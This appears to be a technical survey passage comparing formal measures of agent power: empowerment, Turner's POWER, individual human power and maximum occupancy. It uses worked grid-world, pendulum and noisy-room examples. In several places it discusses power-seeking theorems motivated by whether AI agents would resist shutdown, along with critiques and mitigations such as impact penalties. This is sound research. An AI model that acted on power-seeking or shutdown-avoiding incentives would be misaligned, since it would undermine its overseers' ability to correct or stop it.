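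Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, describe the same algorithm as two alternating steps: infer which action probably caused each result, then shift probability towards actions that are easy to identify from their results. If both buttons are pressed equally often, the probability that the reliable button was pressed is 2/3 when the result is the left door, while the right door can only result from the unreliable button. The error shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$ over $N$ rounds. Every action must start with a probability above zero, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplication and can't raise one from zero.

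### What the sensors contribute

The channel ends at the agent's sensors, so changes the agent can't perceive don't count. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by putting a box on an endless grid and calculating five-step empowerment around it. An immovable box blocks some routes, which lowers empowerment near it from 5.93 to as little as 5.86 bits, or from 61 reachable squares to 58. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

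The agent's effect on the world is the same whether or not it can sense the box. Empowerment therefore measures the control that an agent can sense. A person who unknowingly changes other people's lives gains no empowerment from it, however large the effect. A modeller can also set the agent's concerns by choosing its sensors. If the agent has only a location sensor, for example, its empowerment depends only on where it can go.

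An agent also needs sensors to calculate its own empowerment, because it needs to know where it is starting from. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) distinguishes *context-dependent* empowerment, for an agent that can tell what circumstances it is in, from *context-free* empowerment, for an agent that can't. Salge and colleagues (2014) describe an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. Its one-step empowerment is 2 bits if it knows its location, but its context-free empowerment is zero if it has no idea where it is, because it can't predict where any move will take it.

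In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to arrange up to 20 detectors around an agent near a signal source. The sensor indicated which detector received the strongest signal. Each layout's fitness was its four-step empowerment minus a small penalty per detector. Up to 11 squares from the source, the best layouts were compact blobs that roughly registered the source's position. From 12 squares on, they were arcs that registered only its direction. The researchers hadn't programmed this switch. It supports their suggestion that empowerment could guide the evolution of senses. However, the experiment selected for empowerment directly, whereas in nature empowerment would have to correlate with survival.

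### Climbing one step at a time

Most of the early experiments used the same greedy rule as the cart-and-pole controller: at each step, the agent takes the action that leads to the state with the highest $n$-step empowerment. If an action $a$ has uncertain results, the agent can use the average

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\mathcal{E}_n(s').$$

The agent then repeats the calculation from its new state. Because it looks only $n+1$ steps ahead, it needs a model of only its immediate surroundings.

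A greedy agent in a maze can stop at a local peak, where every neighbouring square has lower empowerment, even if a better square lies further away. Moving systems are less prone to this. A swinging pendulum can't hold its position, so it must sometimes pass through states with lower empowerment, and these may lead to better ones. Salge and colleagues say it's an open question which systems let greedy climbing reach the highest peak.

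### Mazes, a taxi and a pendulum

The first maze was a 10-by-10 grid with internal walls and an agent that could sense its location. Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment across the maze ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits for one step, 1.58 to 3.70 for two, 3.46 to 5.52 for five, and 4.50 to 6.41 for ten. In ten steps, the agent could therefore reach about 23 of the 100 squares from the worst position and 85 from the best. Squares with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other squares. This is useful because computing average distance requires a map of the whole maze, whereas computing empowerment requires a map of only the part within reach. The relationship can fail when something important is more steps away than the horizon covers.

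Jung and colleagues measured three-step empowerment in a standard taxi problem on a five-by-five grid. The taxi could move in four directions, with a 20% chance of a random move, or try to pick up or drop off a passenger. Empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. It was generally high in the centre, but it also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, around the destination. The taxi would need to visit these places to do its job, though nobody had specified that job. The rise at the destination is partly due to how the simulation works, because a successful delivery sends the taxi back to the centre of the grid, which gives it another way to move.

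Their best-known experiment uses a one-metre, one-kilogram pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor could apply one of five torques, from −5 to 5 newton metres, for 0.2 seconds at a time. Its greatest torque was about half of that needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the pendulum had to swing back and forth to gain energy. The controller used three-step empowerment, comparing 125 three-torque sequences, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 added to each state variable. Starting from the hanging position, it swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. A controller designed to reach the upright position as fast as possible moved the pendulum in nearly the same way.

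The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. It also brought a two-part robot, the *acrobot*, into a handstand, but for this the researchers used five-step empowerment and supplied a ready-made balancing action.

These results show that one formula can produce behaviour that engineers usually get by specifying a goal, but not that it can do so without tuning. Jung and colleagues informally chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each experiment, and they set the noise level by trial and error. Salge and colleagues found that a pendulum could end up oscillating or hanging at rest with other time steps and stronger motors. With a strong motor, the agent can reach many states from the bottom, so it has less reason to leave.

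The results also depend on the choice of tasks, since balancing, riding and doing a handstand all involve avoiding states that are hard to recover from. An empowerment-driven controller would not help someone who wanted the pendulum to stay at a slant. Jung and colleagues accept this, but argue that a highly empowered position is a good place to wait when the task is still unknown, as a goalkeeper waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty.

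They also had an agent learn the pendulum's dynamics as it went along. It settled into stable behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps, while RMAX, a standard algorithm with an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states. RMAX eventually did better at the specified task. The difference in speed is partly due to the empowerment agent's statistical model, which generalised between nearby states, while RMAX had to visit the cells of its grid one by one.

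### The cost of computation

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions over ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences. In Jung and colleagues' version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, so they used short sequences and held each action for longer.

In deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues (2014) estimate empowerment by trying a random sample of action sequences and counting the different end states. This count can be too low but never too high. If ten end states are equally likely, 50 samples will almost always find all of them. But if one state comes up 91% of the time and the other nine 1% each, even 100 samples will find fewer than seven on average. The method is therefore least accurate when only a small share of sequences lead to some of the end states. Another approach,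 *impoverished empowerment*, keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where they end.

Continuous states need other methods. They also require assuming some noise, because a perfectly precise channel can have infinite capacity. Jung and colleagues estimate the required integrals from random samples, which was too slow for controlling robots in real time. A faster approximation treats the result of an action as a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise. This reduces the problem to a standard formula but blurs sudden changes, such as a pushable box coming within reach.

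For larger environments, Belikov's 2026 tutorial describes training a neural network to guess which action caused an observed transition. If $q(a|s,s')$ is the network's guess and $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a|s,s') - \log\pi(a|s)\big] \;\le\; I_\pi(A;S'|s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_1(s).$$

The agent can calculate the left side. It is lower than the mutual information under the agent's policy if the network is inaccurate, and that mutual information is lower than empowerment if the policy isn't the best one for sending information. With the two buttons, even a perfect network would give 0.311 bits rather than 0.322 if the agent pressed them equally often. A low estimate may therefore be due to a poor network or policy rather than a lack of control.

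Some other neural methods compare real transitions with mismatched ones. Belikov points out that if the mismatched examples come from different starting states, the estimate becomes

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'|S).$$

The extra term, $I(S;S')$, measures how well the present state predicts the next one. An agent trained on this estimate could earn reward for a predictable future that its actions don't affect.

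Leibfried and colleagues avoid long action sequences by adding up one-step empowerment over time. When they combined this sum with an ordinary task reward, simulated robots did better early in training than with comparable methods and about as well by the end. But a sum of one-step values can miss control that depends on several actions together. In Belikov's example, an agent with no memory takes two actions, each 0 or 1, and then observes only whether they were different. If both actions are random, neither alone gives information about the result, so both one-step values are zero. The two actions together determine the result, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

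## Average optimal value: measuring how well varied goals could be met

Owning a corkscrew can raise a person's empowerment even if they would never want to open a bottle. Average optimal value also depends on how well the agent could achieve its goals. A state's score is how well an agent starting there would do, averaged over many randomly chosen goals, if it pursued each one as well as possible.

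Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a person who is tied up has little power because most goals are out of reach. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent could pursue one goal from there, so to measure how well it could pursue a range of goals, we can average optimal value over those goals.

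This approach also gives a reason to ignore some options. If an agent can stay on either of two squares or keep alternating between them, alternating is a separate path, so it adds to the variety of possible futures. But whatever the rewards are, the agent does at least as well by settling on the better square, so alternating adds nothing to average optimal value. An option adds to average optimal value only if it is best for some goal, and it adds more the further it beats the next best option.

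Experiments in small grid worlds suggest that random goals can be used in place of unknown ones. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) considers a factory robot that might break expensive equipment before anyone could correct its badly specified instructions. Turner proposes penalising the robot for changing how well it could do various other tasks. In the experiments, this penalty made agents behave cautiously even when the other tasks were random and so carried no information about what the designers wanted. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, however, so these agents weren't maximising average optimal value.

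### From average optimal value to POWER

Let $D$ be a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, and let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the optimal value of state $s$ under $R$. The *average optimal value* of the state is

$$V^*_D(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big].$$

Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this, which give

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

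The first correction subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in the starting state. The agent gets this reward whatever it does next, so it doesn't reflect control over the future. The second correction rescales the remaining rewards. Their weights, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards.

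On the dry grid with a reward of 1 in the north-west corner and $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal value was 10 in that corner and 8.1 at the centre. The corrections turn these into $(10-1)/9 = 1$ and $8.1/9 = 0.9$. A state's POWER is the average of its corrected value over all the reward functions in $D$.

In Turner and colleagues' main example, each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent in a terminal state has only one future, in which it collects the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

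Now suppose that the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state, and can stay there too. Once it knows the two rewards, it settles wherever the reward is higher. The chance that two independent draws are both below $x$ is $x^2$, so the higher one has density $2x$ and an average of

$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The POWER of this state is therefore 2/3, for any discount factor. An agent that had to choose before it knew the rewards could expect only 1/2 from either state, so the extra 1/6 comes from choosing after learning them.

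In a third state, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back from any visit. If the neighbour's reward is higher, the agent can collect it only every other step. The first future step, the third and so on bring the better of two draws, while the steps in between bring the home state's reward, which averages 1/2. POWER is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

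or about 0.588 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An option that the agent can use only half the time is worth about half as much.

With $k$ lasting outcomes to choose from, each one step away, POWER is $k/(k+1)$. The second outcome adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. Empowerment over one step is $\log_2 k$ bits, which has no upper limit. Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off because a hundredth option is rarely much better than the best of the other ninety-nine.

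### What "more options, more POWER" means

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have more POWER for most reward distributions. Both "more options" and "most" have technical meanings here.

A policy's *visit distribution* lists the agent's total discounted visits to each state. Multiplying each total by the state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value, so a state's options affect value only through the visit distributions available from it. State $s$ has at least as many options as state $s'$ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from $s'$ into one available from $s$. Visit distributions that are never strictly the best, such as the one produced by alternating between two squares, don't need a match.

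Turner and colleagues define "most" using the *orbit* of a bounded reward distribution, which is the set of all versions of it produced by permuting which states get which rewards. If $s$ has at least as many options as $s'$, then in every orbit, at least as many versions give more POWER to $s$ as give more to $s'$. If $s$ also has some useful options with no counterpart at $s'$, then in at least one orbit, more versions favor $s$ than favor $s'$.

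If the pit on the dry grid has a reward of 1 and the other eight squares have 0, the pit has a POWER of 1. The centre has only 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$, because the agent needs two steps to reach the pit. The orbit has nine versions, one for each square that could hold the reward. In the other eight, the centre has some POWER and the pit has none. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the centre wins by eight to one.

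The proof pairs up versions of the reward distribution. If $s'$ has more POWER than $s$ under one version, swapping the labels produces another version under which $s$ has more. Different versions have different partners, so $s$ has more POWER in at least as many versions as $s'$ does. The two counts can be equal, so "most" can mean as little as half. When the rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them doesn't change the distribution. The orbit then has only one member, so $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ under that distribution.

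### Which goals go into the average

The theorem covers every bounded reward distribution, but the POWER of a particular state still depends on which distribution we choose. If the only possible goal is to be in the pit, the pit has the highest POWER on the grid, even though an agent there can't do anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER doesn't distinguish control from luck, since a state scores well if it brings high reward whatever the agent does. Subtracting the starting state's reward doesn't solve this, because the agent keeps collecting reward afterwards. Independent, identical reward distributions across states avoid the problem because they favour no state in advance, but the measure then depends on choosing to ignore what the agent might want.

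Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether counting permutations tells us much about real agents. Turner and colleagues, who wanted to know whether artificial agents would tend to resist being switched off, model shutdown as a terminal state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent does nothing but count sheep and can move around but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With 99 dream states that an agent can move between or stay in, and independent uniform rewards, POWER in Dreamland is 99/100, compared with 1/2 for the single terminal state. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states. Thorstad finds this reply attractive, but it requires giving up the assumption that every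 assignment of rewards to states deserves equal weight.

Thorstad also argues that permuted goals need not be goals that the agent could easily have had. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would not have swapped those values with a slightly different upbringing. Adding crimes to the list of possible actions increases the number of permutations in which a crime is best, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

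These objections weaken predictions of behaviour more than they weaken POWER as a measure of a position. We can ask how useful a situation would be for a wide range of goals without believing that those goals are equally likely, but we have to choose the range, and the ranking of states can change with that choice. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds a similar limit using a utility for each final outcome instead of rewards at each step, and treating power as something that would help most agents with randomly generated utilities. On any such notion of power, many pairs of options can't be ranked until we know more about the agent's final goals.

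### Most goals can favour the road with less POWER

Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour. An agent chooses between two roads, rewards are independent and uniform, and $\gamma$ approaches 1. The first road leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and the second to a state with 2/3. Yet the first road is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the second for two thirds.

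These numbers come from the following layout. The first road leads to an inn, where the agent can stay forever or continue to a fork. The second road leads straight to the fork, from which the agent must go on to one of two towns and can stay in either. An agent at the inn can choose among three lasting outcomes, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. An agent at the fork has only two to choose from, and the best of two draws averages 2/3.

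The inn has the highest of the three rewards a third of the time, and then the first road is best. Otherwise one of the towns is best, and stopping at the inn delays the agent's arrival by a step. The direct road is therefore best for twice as many reward functions as the first road. But wrongly taking the first road loses the agent at most one step's worth of reward, while wrongly taking the direct road means missing the inn's higher reward on every later step. POWER reflects the size of these losses and a count of reward functions does not, so the two can give different answers without either being wrong.

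### The lottery ticket

POWER assumes the agent always follows the best policy, even one it has no way of finding. "Pick the winning numbers" is a policy, so by this definition anyone who fills in a lottery ticket has the power to win, which Turner and colleagues agree seems wrong.

One example of the problem is an agent that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half of these actions take it to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, one leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. A perfectly informed agent can choose from three outcomes on the right and only two on the left. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost never discover the two rare actions, so in practice it has more choice on the left.

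Their answer is to measure POWER relative to the policies that an agent actually has. Let $\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)$ be the policy that the agent would follow if its reward function were $R$, which we can think of as the best policy it knows about. Then

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

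For a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the results are as follows:

| What the agent knows | At the start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The ranking of the left-hand and right-hand states reverses once the agent learns about the rare actions. An agent can therefore gain this kind of power by moving to a better state or by learning more about the state it is in.

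Empowerment has the same weakness. The channel capacity is 1 bit on the left and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits on the right, because the maximisation can select the two rare actions even if the agent can't. Relative POWER deals with the problem, but it requires a model of what the agent would do for every possible goal, which Turner and colleagues do not specify.

### Power metrics for people who make mistakes

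Heitzig and Potham base their measure on such a model. They want an AI system to protect and increase the power of the people around it without having to guess what those people want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a person's power as, in effect, the number of goals the person can freely choose to reach, given their information, their cognitive abilities and the behaviour of others. The system models each person as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning. It also assumes that people plan for the worst thing it might do, which gives the system a reason to make binding promises.

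Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a simpler version that works with any model of how people would act for each goal. A goal $g$ is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The person's *capability* $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the discounted probability that they will reach it if they try, according to the model. Individual power is then

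$$I(s) = \log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

This measure differs from POWER in two ways besides its treatment of mistakes. Each goal is either met or not, so no single goal can dominate the total by offering a huge reward. It also adds up the capabilities rather than averaging them, so including an unreachable goal doesn't change the total, whereas it would lower an average.

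The exponent $\zeta$ expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose which of two coins to flip, and each coin leads to one of two different outcomes. With $\zeta = 2$, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, the first person's sum is $1 + 1 = 2$, or 1 bit. The second person can reach each of four outcomes with probability 1/2, so the sum is $4 \times (\frac12)^2 = 1$, or 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit for both.

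Human error most clearly affects the ideal number of options. Suppose a person faces $k$ buttons, each of which achieves a different goal, and is about 20 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, five buttons give 1.80 bits of power, 19 give 2.40 bits, and 100 give only 1.51 bits, because with 100 buttons the person would press the right one only 17% of the time. Heitzig and Potham show that power peaks at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ buttons, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. A system that maximised the person's empowerment would keep adding buttons beyond that number.

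The two measures are closer for a perfectly rational person making a single choice. If every outcome is also a goal and $\zeta = 1$, individual power is never lower than empowerment. In the Blahut–Arimoto example with the reliable and unreliable buttons, the person can open the left door for certain and the right door half the time, so individual power is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$ bits, while empowerment is 0.322 bits.

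Empowerment and average optimal value can favour different choices when some outcomes matter to no goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person control over either a board of seven switches or the four things the person might want, but not both. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment, because the person can flip any one of them or none at each step, but they don't let the person reach any of the four goals. The other arrangement provides only 3.70 bits but lets the person reach whichever goal they have. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore give the person the switches.

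Even without useless switches, the measures often rank states differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score derived from individual power. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

However, the case against the switches depends on which goals are listed. If a modeller adds "the third switch is up", the board becomes useful. Heitzig and Potham replace a distribution over rewards with a list of goals, but someone still has to write the list. They warn that a poorly chosen list, or an overly optimistic model of human behaviour, could lead a system into "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

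## Whether uncontrollable randomness counts as an option

A list of goals determines which outcomes matter, but we still have to decide how much credit a situation deserves for outcomes that nobody in it can choose. The room with the unwired buttons has the same path entropy as the room with six working doors, but its empowerment is zero. Its POWER is the value of a garden picked at random, the same as for a room with a single door.

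### Control, redundancy and noise

Suppose an agent in a known state takes an action $A$ and arrives in a state $S'$. The definition of mutual information rearranges to

$$H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S'|A).$$

The first term on the right is *control*, the part of the variety that the agent's actions select. The second is *noise*, the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. The identity holds however the agent chooses its actions.

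On the dry grid, an agent at the centre that picks its five moves equally often has a state entropy of 2.322 bits, all of it control. On the wet floor, where one step in five fails, the state entropy is 2.223 bits, with 1.645 bits of control and 0.578 bits of noise. The total is slightly lower than on the dry grid because every failed step ends on the same square. Noise therefore doesn't always raise state entropy, since it can reduce the control term by more than the noise term it adds.

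The maximum occupancy principle also counts the variety of the actions themselves, which requires a second identity:

$$H(A,S') = I(A;S') + H(A|S') + H(S'|A).$$

The new term, $H(A|S')$, is *redundancy*, the uncertainty that remains about which action the agent took once the result is known. On the wet floor it is 0.677 bits, because an observer who finds the agent still at the centre can't tell whether it chose to stay or slipped.

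Over one step, the score that the maximum occupancy principle gives to a state is

$$\alpha H(A) + \beta H(S'|A) = \alpha\,I(A;S') + \alpha\,H(A|S') + \beta\,H(S'|A).$$

With equal weights, control, redundancy and noise all count the same. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the noise but keeps the redundancy. Empowerment keeps only the control term, at the highest value that any distribution over actions can give it. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, stress that empowerment therefore measures what an agent can intentionally bring about, and not the spread of a system that merely diffuses. (They place a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing, in which an action starts off each path, in the same family.)

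### Three rooms with four buttons

Three imaginary rooms show how these terms differ. Each room has four buttons, and pressing one sends the visitor to a cell with no exit, so the visitor makes only one choice.

- In Room K ("known"), each button leads to its own cell.
- In Room S ("scrambled"), every button leads to one of the same eight cells at random.
- In Room M ("mixed"), each button has two cells of its own and leads to one of them at random.

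The entropies below are in bits and are calculated for a visitor who presses all four buttons equally often. For POWER, rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| | Room K | Room S | Room M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| State entropy (control + noise) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Action entropy (control + redundancy) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
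| Action-state entropy (all three) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

State entropy gives Room S and Room M the same score, although the buttons do nothing in one and always have an effect in the other. Both rooms score higher than Room K, the only room where the visitor can choose exactly where to go. Path entropy over a longer horizon gives the same scores, because nothing more happens once the visitor is in a cell.

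Empowerment is the same in Room K and Room M, so it isn't a simple penalty on noise. Belikov gives a second form of the same quantity that explains why:

$$I(A;S') = H(A) - H(A|S').$$

In this form, a bit of control is lost only when the result leaves the action uncertain. In Room M, anyone who sees the visitor's cell knows which button the visitor pressed, despite the bit of noise inside each pair of cells.

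Noise lowers empowerment when it makes the effects of different actions overlap. Suppose someone rewires Room M to have only four cells, arranged in a ring, and each button leads at random to one of two neighbouring cells. Each button is as noisy as before, but it now shares one cell with each of the buttons next to it. Empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. The visitor can get that 1 bit using only two opposite buttons, whose cells don't overlap.

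POWER is lower in Room M than in Room K even though the buttons' effects never overlap. The visitor stays in one cell forever, so POWER is simply the expected reward of the cell under the best choice. In Room K, the visitor picks the best of four rewards, which averages 4/5. In Room M, each button offers the average of two rewards, and averaging pulls the offers towards the middle. The average of two independent uniform draws is below $x$ with probability

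$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 2x^2 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12,\\ 1-2(1-x)^2 & \text{if } x > \tfrac12,\end{cases}$$

and the best of four such averages has an expected value of $1-\int_0^1 F(x)^4\,dx \approx 0.712$. If the visitor could choose freely among the eight cells, the figure would be 8/9. In Room S, all four buttons offer the same lottery over eight rewards, so choosing among them gains nothing.

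This penalty depends on which cells the goals distinguish. If the two cells behind each button always had equal rewards, Room M would score 0.80, the same as Room K. A defender of empowerment could say that the noise in Room M is harmless variety. A defender of POWER could answer that the noise may instead decide which of two medicines the visitor gets, and that a measure that treats both cases alike is incomplete. The rewards in the table vary separately for each cell, which is the assumption least favourable to Room M.

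Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power lets a modeller settle this by choosing an exponent, $\zeta$. Each goal here is to reach a particular cell, and the visitor presses the best button for it. At $\zeta = 1$, Rooms K, S and M score 2, 0 and 2 bits, the same as their empowerment. At $\zeta = 2$, they score 2, −3 and 1 bits, so Room M loses a bit for its unreliability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that $\zeta$ must exceed 1 to satisfy an axiom under which reliable attainment is preferred to uncertain attainment, although their theorems also allow $\zeta = 1$.

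Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments suggest that such measures agree less when outcomes are noisier. In each environment, a person chose among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if the actions had been reliable. They also computed how much an observer of the outcome would learn about the person's goal, and compared that with a score derived from individual power. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.72 when most actions had one or two likely outcomes, but 0.57 when the probabilities were more even.

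### Buttons that do nothing

With its usual weights, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the maximum occupancy principle measures only action entropy, so it gives all three rooms 2 bits. The visitor in Room S can vary the button presses as much as the visitor in Room K, and the score does not depend on whether the presses have any effect.

Any positive $\beta$ breaks this tie in favour of the noisier rooms. Room K scores 2 bits, Room M $2+\beta$ and Room S $2+3\beta$, which is the opposite of POWER's ranking. Suppose a maximum occupancy agent with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and no discounting stands in a corridor with a door to each room. It enters Room S 73% of the time, Room M 18% and Room K 9%. These probabilities make all 44 combinations of button and cell equally likely, and 32 of them are in Room S.

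### A noisy step along a line

The same trade-off appears when states vary continuously. Suppose an agent on a line moves from $x$ to

$$x' = x + a + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the step it chooses and $\varepsilon$ is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $N$. The agent's effort is limited, so that the variance of its own steps can be at most 3. Steps from a normal distribution with that variance maximise both the entropy of the new position and the information that the position carries about the step:

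$$h(x') = \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(3+N)\big), \qquad C = \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{3}{N}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the version of entropy for continuous variables and $C$ is the channel capacity, or empowerment.

| Noise variance | Entropy of the new position | Entropy due to noise | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 bits | 2.05 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3.34 bits | 2.84 bits | 0.5 bits |

When the noise variance rises from 1 to 3, the future becomes more varied and the agent's influence on it halves. An agent that wanted the most varied position would choose the noisier line, while one that wanted the most influence would choose the quieter line. More noise always means more entropy in this example, unlike on the wet floor, because the noise spreads the results out instead of piling them up on one square.

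As the noise disappears, the entropy falls only to 2.84 bits, but empowerment grows without limit. Empowerment is 4.12 bits when the noise variance is 0.01, and each further hundredfold reduction in the variance adds about 3.3 bits. Methods for continuous worlds therefore assume some noise.

*C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe learning for mobile robots, argues that such noise need not affect an agent's choices. If the noise is equally strong in every state, it subtracts the same constant from every state's capacity, so the states with the highest empowerment stay the same. This works when the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions, but large noise can change the ranking even if it is equal everywhere. For example, an agent might be able to push along one direction with a variance of 15 in one state, and along two directions with a variance of 3 each in another. If the noise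 in each direction has a variance of 1, both states have 2 bits of empowerment. If the noise variance is 0.01, the state with two directions has more empowerment, 8.23 bits compared with 5.28. If it is 10, the state with one direction has more, 0.66 bits compared with 0.38.

### Occupancy-maximising agents in noisy worlds

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues test the maximum occupancy principle on these questions in three simulations where one part of the world is random and the rest is predictable. The first is the noisy room, a spatial version of the "noisy TV" problem. In the original problem, a machine rewarded for surprising observations can watch a screen of random static forever, because the static never stops being surprising.

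The world has four rooms of five by five squares, connected by small openings, with a food source in a corner of each room. The agent has up to nine actions, moving in one of eight directions or staying put. Each step uses one unit of energy from a reserve of 100, which the agent refills by visiting any food source. In the bottom-right room, every action moves the agent to a random neighbouring square or leaves it in place, all with equal probability. Away from the walls, each step there adds $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of noise. At $\beta = 0.3$, this noise contributes 0.95 bits per step, on top of the 3.17 bits of action entropy that the agent could also have in the other rooms.

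Agents spent more time in the noisy room as $\beta$ increased, and less as the discount factor $\gamma$ increased. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute the second result to the risk of starvation. An agent in the noisy room can't steer towards the food in the corner, so it might starve, and a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the varied steps it would miss by dying.

The second simulation uses a pole hinged on a cart. The run ends if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The agent can push the cart strongly or weakly to either side, or not push it. On the left half of the track, pushes always work. On the right half, each push fails with probability $\eta$, and the cart then moves as if the agent had not pushed it.

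Agents spent more time on the right half as $\beta$ increased, at every value of $\eta$. With $\beta = 0$, they avoided the right half, and did so more strongly when pushes failed there more often. With $\beta = 1$, they were most attracted to the right half at an intermediate value of $\eta$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare this to stochastic resonance in physics, where a moderate amount of noise has the largest effect.

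A calculation for a single push accounts for much of the pattern. Suppose each of the five choices, when it works, leads to a different state. The best attainable scores, in bits, are then as follows:

| Failure probability $\eta$ | Occupancy, $\beta = 0$ | Occupancy, $\beta = 1$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as on the left half) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 2.71 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
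| 0.9 | 2.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

A push that fails half the time is the least predictable, and a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works. The bonus for noise is therefore largest when half the pushes fail, while the danger of dropping the pole keeps growing with the failure rate. With $\beta = 0$, a single push scores the same on both sides even when no push ever works on the right, so the agents must avoid the right half only because a pole they can't correct later falls over.

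Depending on $\beta$ and $\eta$, agents that spent more time on the random side could have considerably shorter lives, even with a discount factor of 0.99. Far-sightedness made agents less attracted to noise in these simulations but didn't guarantee that they would resist it.

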